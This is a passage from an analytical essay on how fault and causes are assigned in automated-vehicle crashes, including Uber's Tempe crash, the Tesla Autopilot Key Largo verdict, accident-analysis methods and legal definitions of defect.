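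They wrongly state that the NTSB declared Uber's inadequate safety culture the official cause of the Tempe crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and attributed three contributing factors to the company's safety culture. They treat Williston similarly, although the title of the NTSB announcement they cite lists driver errors first. Correcting this moves the main responsibility from the company to a person, but it doesn't support the technical explanation, since operator distraction is not a software fault either.

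The Watson case fits their conclusion less well. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on the tool over five years. Privacy law kept Watson from using patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to use. Raji and Dobbe add that in 2018 a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and that Watson could not learn from so few cases. They say the programme closed as a result, but the article they cite for the closure dates from 2017, before the drug. They also give a largely technical explanation, that machine learning was poorly suited to the task. The case was a failed product rather than an accident, because no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on real patients.

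"Hardly ever" is a claim about frequency, which a few cases cannot support. Even if Raji and Dobbe had picked three accidents at random and found no malfunction in any of them, malfunctions could still cause 63 per cent of all accidents, because at that rate three random accidents would all be free of malfunctions about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). In fact, they picked cases to match definitions. The cases do support their narrower argument that the technical list lacks words for some important causes, since one clear example is enough to show this. They do not dismiss technical work, and they also complain that safety researchers neglect mistakes in everyday engineering, such as integration and maintenance.

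### Eight methods, one crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues analysed the Tempe crash with eight different methods. They wanted to recommend a method for a proposed British body that would investigate road crashes. The same team used the same sources for every analysis, so most of the differences in the results come from the methods.

| Method | What the analyst draws | What it brought out in Tempe |
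|---|---|---|
| STEP | A timeline for each person and vehicle | The driver's glances, the pedestrian's crossing and the car's late response, but nothing about managers or regulators |
| Bow-Tie | Threats on one side of a hazard, consequences on the other | Six threats, each with a defence that failed, but nothing about policy |
| Fault tree | The conditions that together produced the crash | Eight-hour shifts, working alone and complacency as likely reasons for the driver's inattention |
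| FRAM | The system's functions and how their performance varies | 7 of 13 functions did not perform as safe operation required |
| EAST-BN | Networks of tasks, information and agents | Problems with 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 items of information and 5 of 19 agents |
| HFACS | A checklist of failures, from unsafe acts up to the organisation | Uber gave the driver too many tasks and did not identify risky behaviour |
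| STAMP-CAST | Leveson's control loops | Missing controls at every level, including a lack of rules for testing automated cars |
| AcciMap | A map of decisions, from the equipment up to international bodies | 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events |

The methods differ most in how far from the car an analyst looks for causes. STEP alone would give an analyst no reason to recommend anything to a government, while the AcciMap led to 21 possible recommendations, from international testing standards to a fence along the central reservation.

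HFACS and FRAM also describe the same behaviour differently. In HFACS, the driver's alleged viewing of a television programme is a "routine violation". In FRAM, her inattention is one of several variations in performance that combined to cause the crash. A manager may look for someone to discipline after reading about a violation, but is more likely to ask whether anyone could do the job reliably for eight hours if the report describes variation.

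Stanton and colleagues recommend AcciMap, but their comparison favours it somewhat. They scored the methods themselves, and took two of their four sets of criteria from Jens Rasmussen, the safety researcher who created AcciMap. They acknowledge that its good score on one of these sets is no surprise. They also report little evidence that different analysts would reach the same result with most of the methods. With AcciMap, each analyst decides which actors to include, so another team might not include the same 19.

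A broad method cannot correct factual errors either. The team wrote before the NTSB published its final report and relied on a short preliminary report and news stories. They describe the place where the woman crossed as unlit and recommend better lighting, but the NTSB found that street lights illuminated the road.

### What a wider search found at Uber

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, had the final NTSB report and much else: 48 documents in all, made up of 18 from the investigation, 7 from Uber and 23 press reports. Macrae labelled every relevant detail, compared the labels and merged them into broader patterns until these accounted for all the main failures in the documents. This produced 24 patterns in five domains:

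- Structural risks concern how a failure spreads. The one-second delay before emergency action gave a hazard time to become critical.
- Organisational risks include missing roles and weak supervision. Nobody at Uber had the dedicated job of managing operational safety.
- Technological risks come from what the machine can and cannot do. In the three weeks before the crash, the cars reportedly needed a human to intervene every one to three miles.
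- Epistemic risks concern what an organisation knows. Serious near misses, including a car that drove on the pavement, reportedly waited several days for a review.
- Cultural risks come from shared values and beliefs. Uber's staff had no authority to stop the tests if they thought the cars were unsafe.

The press reports suggest possible motives that the NTSB did not explore. In November 2017 Uber reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and within days engineers removed emergency braking from the self-driving system. Uber's self-driving unit aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018, while the company's new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the unit. A few days before the crash, a worried manager recommended that staff "not drive the cars more than is necessary".

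If these reports are accurate, commercial pressure shaped the software itself, which makes it hard to separate technical causes from organisational ones. But the reports depend on what company insiders told journalists, and Macrae acknowledges that some of the coverage is disputed. Macrae also read the documents with existing accident theories in mind, including Perrow's and Vaughan's, so the results unsurprisingly contain versions of their ideas.

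The larger weakness is the lack of a comparison with other developers, which may have had equally ambitious deadlines without killing anyone. Uber does seem to have been unusual in one respect, because staff at other developers could reportedly halt testing as a matter of course. Macrae presents the five domains as a provisional framework based on one case.

Many facts appear in more than one domain. The decision to put one operator in each car instead of two is an organisational risk because it weakened supervision, an epistemic risk because it left fewer people to notice odd behaviour, and a cultural risk because of its reported link to a push for more miles. Because of this overlap, counting the patterns cannot show what share of the crash was organisational.

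### Why the shares add up to 300 per cent

Even perfect information about an accident would not produce shares of that kind. Suppose that a system makes a million decisions a year. The software misses a hazard in 1 decision out of 1,000, the person supervising it overlooks half of those misses, and a backup fails in one out of five of the cases that remain. If the three are independent, the chance that a decision ends in an injury is

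1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10,000

so the system injures 100 people a year.

Perfect software, a perfect supervisor or a perfect backup would each prevent all 100 injuries. The attributable share of a failure is the proportion of the harm that would disappear without it, so each of the three failures has a share of 100 per cent, and the shares add up to 300 per cent. One newspaper could truthfully report that software errors contributed to every injury, and another could report the same of human error.

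Credit for partial improvements is no easier to divide. If the company halves the software's error rate, it prevents 50 injuries. If it then halves the supervisor's, it prevents another 25. In the reverse order, better supervision prevents 50 and better software 25. The total is 75 either way, so the credit each improvement gets depends only on which came first.

Shares can also add up to less than 100 per cent. If either of two faults would have caused the injury alone, correcting only one would not have prevented it, so each has a share of zero.

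A company would do better to compare remedies by their cost per injury prevented. In the example, halving the backup's failure rate would prevent as many injuries as halving the software's error rate, and might be far cheaper. A failure's rarity does not determine whether it is the best one to fix, though the rarest failure often looks like the real cause because a software miss stands out more than a supervisor who overlooks half of those misses every week.

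Stanton and colleagues' fault tree for the Tempe crash joins all its branches with "and", which implies that the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. This is plausible for the disabled emergency braking but harder to defend for the pedestrian's drug use, because a sober person might have crossed in the same place.

### Where investigators stop asking why

An investigator has to stop somewhere when tracing an accident's causes, because every cause has causes of its own. The operator in Tempe could look down unnoticed because supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and Uber had no safety department that might have made them watch. Uber could test without one because Arizona required little of it. According to Stanton and colleagues, Uber was in Arizona because California had revoked its test cars' registrations and Arizona's governor had encouraged it to come.

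People investigating an accident usually stop looking for causes when the evidence runs out, they reach the limit of their job, or they find something they know how to fix. These practical reasons don't show that the last cause found is the most important. Police officers look for an offence, so they can stop at the driver's actions. The NTSB can make recommendations to companies and governments, so it has reason to keep looking. If researchers built one database from police reports and another from AcciMaps of the same crashes, the first would probably show mostly driver error and the second mostly failures of management and regulation.

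A stopping point does little harm if the investigator explains it. The trouble starts when readers take it for a discovery about the accident.

Hindsight also distorts the search for causes. According to Macrae, police calculated that the pedestrian in Tempe needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car. That takes about half a second at a normal walking pace. If she had set out half a second earlier, Uber would have had the same software and supervisors, but hardly any of Macrae's 48 documents would exist.

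Uber's managers should be judged on what they could have known before anyone died. Some of the evidence was clearly available to them by then, such as the operators' reports of people crossing away from crosswalks. It is less clear that anyone should have foreseen how the software would respond to a woman pushing a bicycle at that spot.

Green, in *Death By Uber Part 2*, criticises the Tempe police for concluding that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. Green argues that their test of how far a driver could see was misguided, that they misunderstood the research on reaction times, and that they wrongly applied figures for ordinary drivers to someone supervising a self-driving car. The last objection is the most important here because a supervisor must realise that the car is not going to brake before deciding to step in, which an ordinary driver doesn't have to do. The NTSB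 made its own measurements and also thought that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so the conclusion doesn't rest on the police report alone. But any estimate that uses reaction times from ordinary driving may overstate the operator's fault.

### A jury divides the fault

Courts stop tracing causes at the parties in front of them, because they can't hold anyone else liable. They also have to put a sum of money on the causes they find.

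On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, both of whom had been next to the Chevrolet (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

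Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains why the judge let a jury hear the case against Tesla. The company's instructions warned drivers not to use Autopilot on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic, but the driver, McGee, could still switch it on there. If he ignored the car's audible warnings to pay attention, he received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot, but he could restore it just by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had collected 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the journey that ended in the crash. An expert for the victims' side said that a longer wait after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

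In August 2025 the jury found that both a defect in Autopilot and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm. It assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The percentages add up to 100 because the jury was dividing responsibility for the damages. They don't mean that a better Autopilot would have prevented a third of the harm. The jury treated both the defect and the negligence as causes of the same deaths and injuries, much as in the example where each cause has a 100 per cent share, and then judged responsibility separately.

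The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury punished Tesla heavily even though it held the driver mainly responsible. The two findings are compatible, because punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved rather than on its share of the fault. Tesla disputes that it behaved badly enough to justify them, and says that a Florida appeals court had already rejected punitive damages on nearly identical evidence in another case.

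### Tesla's case for a single cause

Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) argues that the driver, McGee, was the sole cause of the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and his hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. He also admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. These facts show that McGee's conduct was a cause of the crash, but they don't rule out a second necessary cause.

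Tesla has a stronger argument when it questions whether a different design would have changed the outcome. If the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot for the rest of the journey, he might have watched the road more carefully, or he might equally have dropped his phone, reached for it and hit the same parked car. Nobody can repeat the journey with a longer lockout, so the jury had to rely on expert opinion, which Tesla calls speculation.

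Tesla also warns against hindsight, an argument that has some support in Florida law because juries must consider the state of the art when the car was made. According to Tesla, more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019. Only one, a Cadillac with a hands-free system, used maps to restrict where drivers could switch it on, and only four used a camera to monitor the driver. The Model S had detected the parked Chevrolet, but in a "shadow mode" that collected data and could not brake. Tesla says braking for objects outside the lane would have caused dangerous false alarms, a trade-off Uber and Ford also made.

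These points are persuasive about technology that few companies had adopted, but less so about the checks on the driver. Raji and Dobbe quote the NTSB's finding on the Williston crash that monitoring how the driver handled the steering wheel was not an effective way to keep drivers engaged. That finding was published in 2017, two years before the Key Largo crash. Tesla was already locking drivers out after repeated warnings, so it could have made the lockout longer without inventing anything new.

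In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber has asked the appeals court not to make carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or roughly $130 million.

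Tesla warns that verdicts like this one will discourage companies from adding features that save lives. That argument depends on whether the feature saves lives. The insurance institute found no lower crash rate for Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation, though its comparison did not cover Tesla.

One verdict is weak evidence about Autopilot crashes in general. Marquette Law School notes that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash, in a case where the driver who sued had been drinking. In another case, Tesla settled on the eve of trial with the family of a man whose car had hit a barrier while he played a game on his phone. A tally of verdicts would therefore partly reflect who sued and who settled.

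### What counts as a defect

Regulators can find a defect without deciding who caused any particular crash. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. No part had broken, but the recall was issued because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but went ahead with the recall, sending the cars a software update with extra warnings and checks.

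Tesla's motion quotes NHTSA's later description of a "mismatch" between a "weak driver engagement system" and Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities". Tesla replies that the agency reached this view five years after the Key Largo crash, and that Autopilot's driver-engagement checks met industry standards in 2019. NHTSA and Tesla could both be right, because a recall is meant to reduce future risk and does not require proof that the company was careless when it designed the car.

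Ford used the word "defect" much more narrowly in 2026. After the NTSB announced its findings on the two BlueCruise crashes, a Ford spokesperson said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is consistent with the NTSB's account, in which the system worked as Ford had designed it. But the weak driver monitoring that the NTSB criticised resembles the problem that led to the Autopilot recall.

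The table applies four definitions of a defect to a car that does too little to keep its driver's attention on the road. The second and third are the tests Florida's courts use.

| What makes a product defective | Are weak checks on the driver a defect? |
|---|---|
| A part breaks or does not meet its specification | No, if the checks work as designed |
| It is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or reasonably foreseeable use | It depends on what buyers expect |
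| A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | It depends on what else the company could have done, and the drawbacks |
| Its controls may not be enough to prevent dangerous misuse, as in the Autopilot recall | Yes |

Under the consumer-expectations test, advertising can be evidence of a defect. Marquette Law School describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". A jury deciding what buyers expected would have to consider the video, even though an engineer checking the car against its specification could ignore it. Tesla objects that the victims' lawyers used Elon Musk's predictions about future cars to distract the jury from what the 2019 model could do. Such predictions are poor evidence of what a car can do, but they may influence what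 its buyers expect.

Whether Raji and Dobbe's conclusion is true also depends on the definition of a technical defect. The Tesla at Williston did not recognise the lorry across its path, gave no warning and did not brake. On the narrowest definition, nothing malfunctioned, because the car was never designed to handle that situation. If the definition includes what users may reasonably expect, the same crash could count as evidence of a technical defect. Any claim that technical defects cause few or many accidents therefore needs to come with a definition.

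### The person closest to the crash

Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. The person blamed for an accident protects the technology and the company in the same way, and Elish is concerned that this person may have had little control over what the system did.

The criminal case over Tempe partly fits this description. In 2019 Arizona prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 the state charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. She was the only person convicted, although she had not designed the braking delay or decided that operators should work alone.

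Criminal law makes this outcome more likely, even if nobody sets out to protect a company. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed an offence, and it is much easier to show that one person was looking at a phone than which manager committed a crime by failing to set up a safety department. A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, as the Florida jury did, but a criminal court can only judge the people prosecutors charge.

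A person in a moral crumple zone can also be at fault. Bainbridge and later psychologists would predict that an operator would lose concentration after a long, uneventful shift. Using a phone against the company's rules is different, because the operator could have left it in a bag. McGee also chose to speed, ignore repeated warnings and take his eyes off the road to find his phone.

In some crashes the automation may have contributed very little. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla ran into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Blaming Autopilot for that death would require evidence that it had contributed in some other way, for example by confusing the driver about who was in control.

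Knowing how other people behave in the same job helps separate personal fault from bad job design. If most of Uber's operators used their phones, replacing one of them would have changed little, and the company should have redesigned the work. If hardly any did, the operator's own conduct explains more of the accident. Uber checked its operators too rarely to establish how common phone use was.
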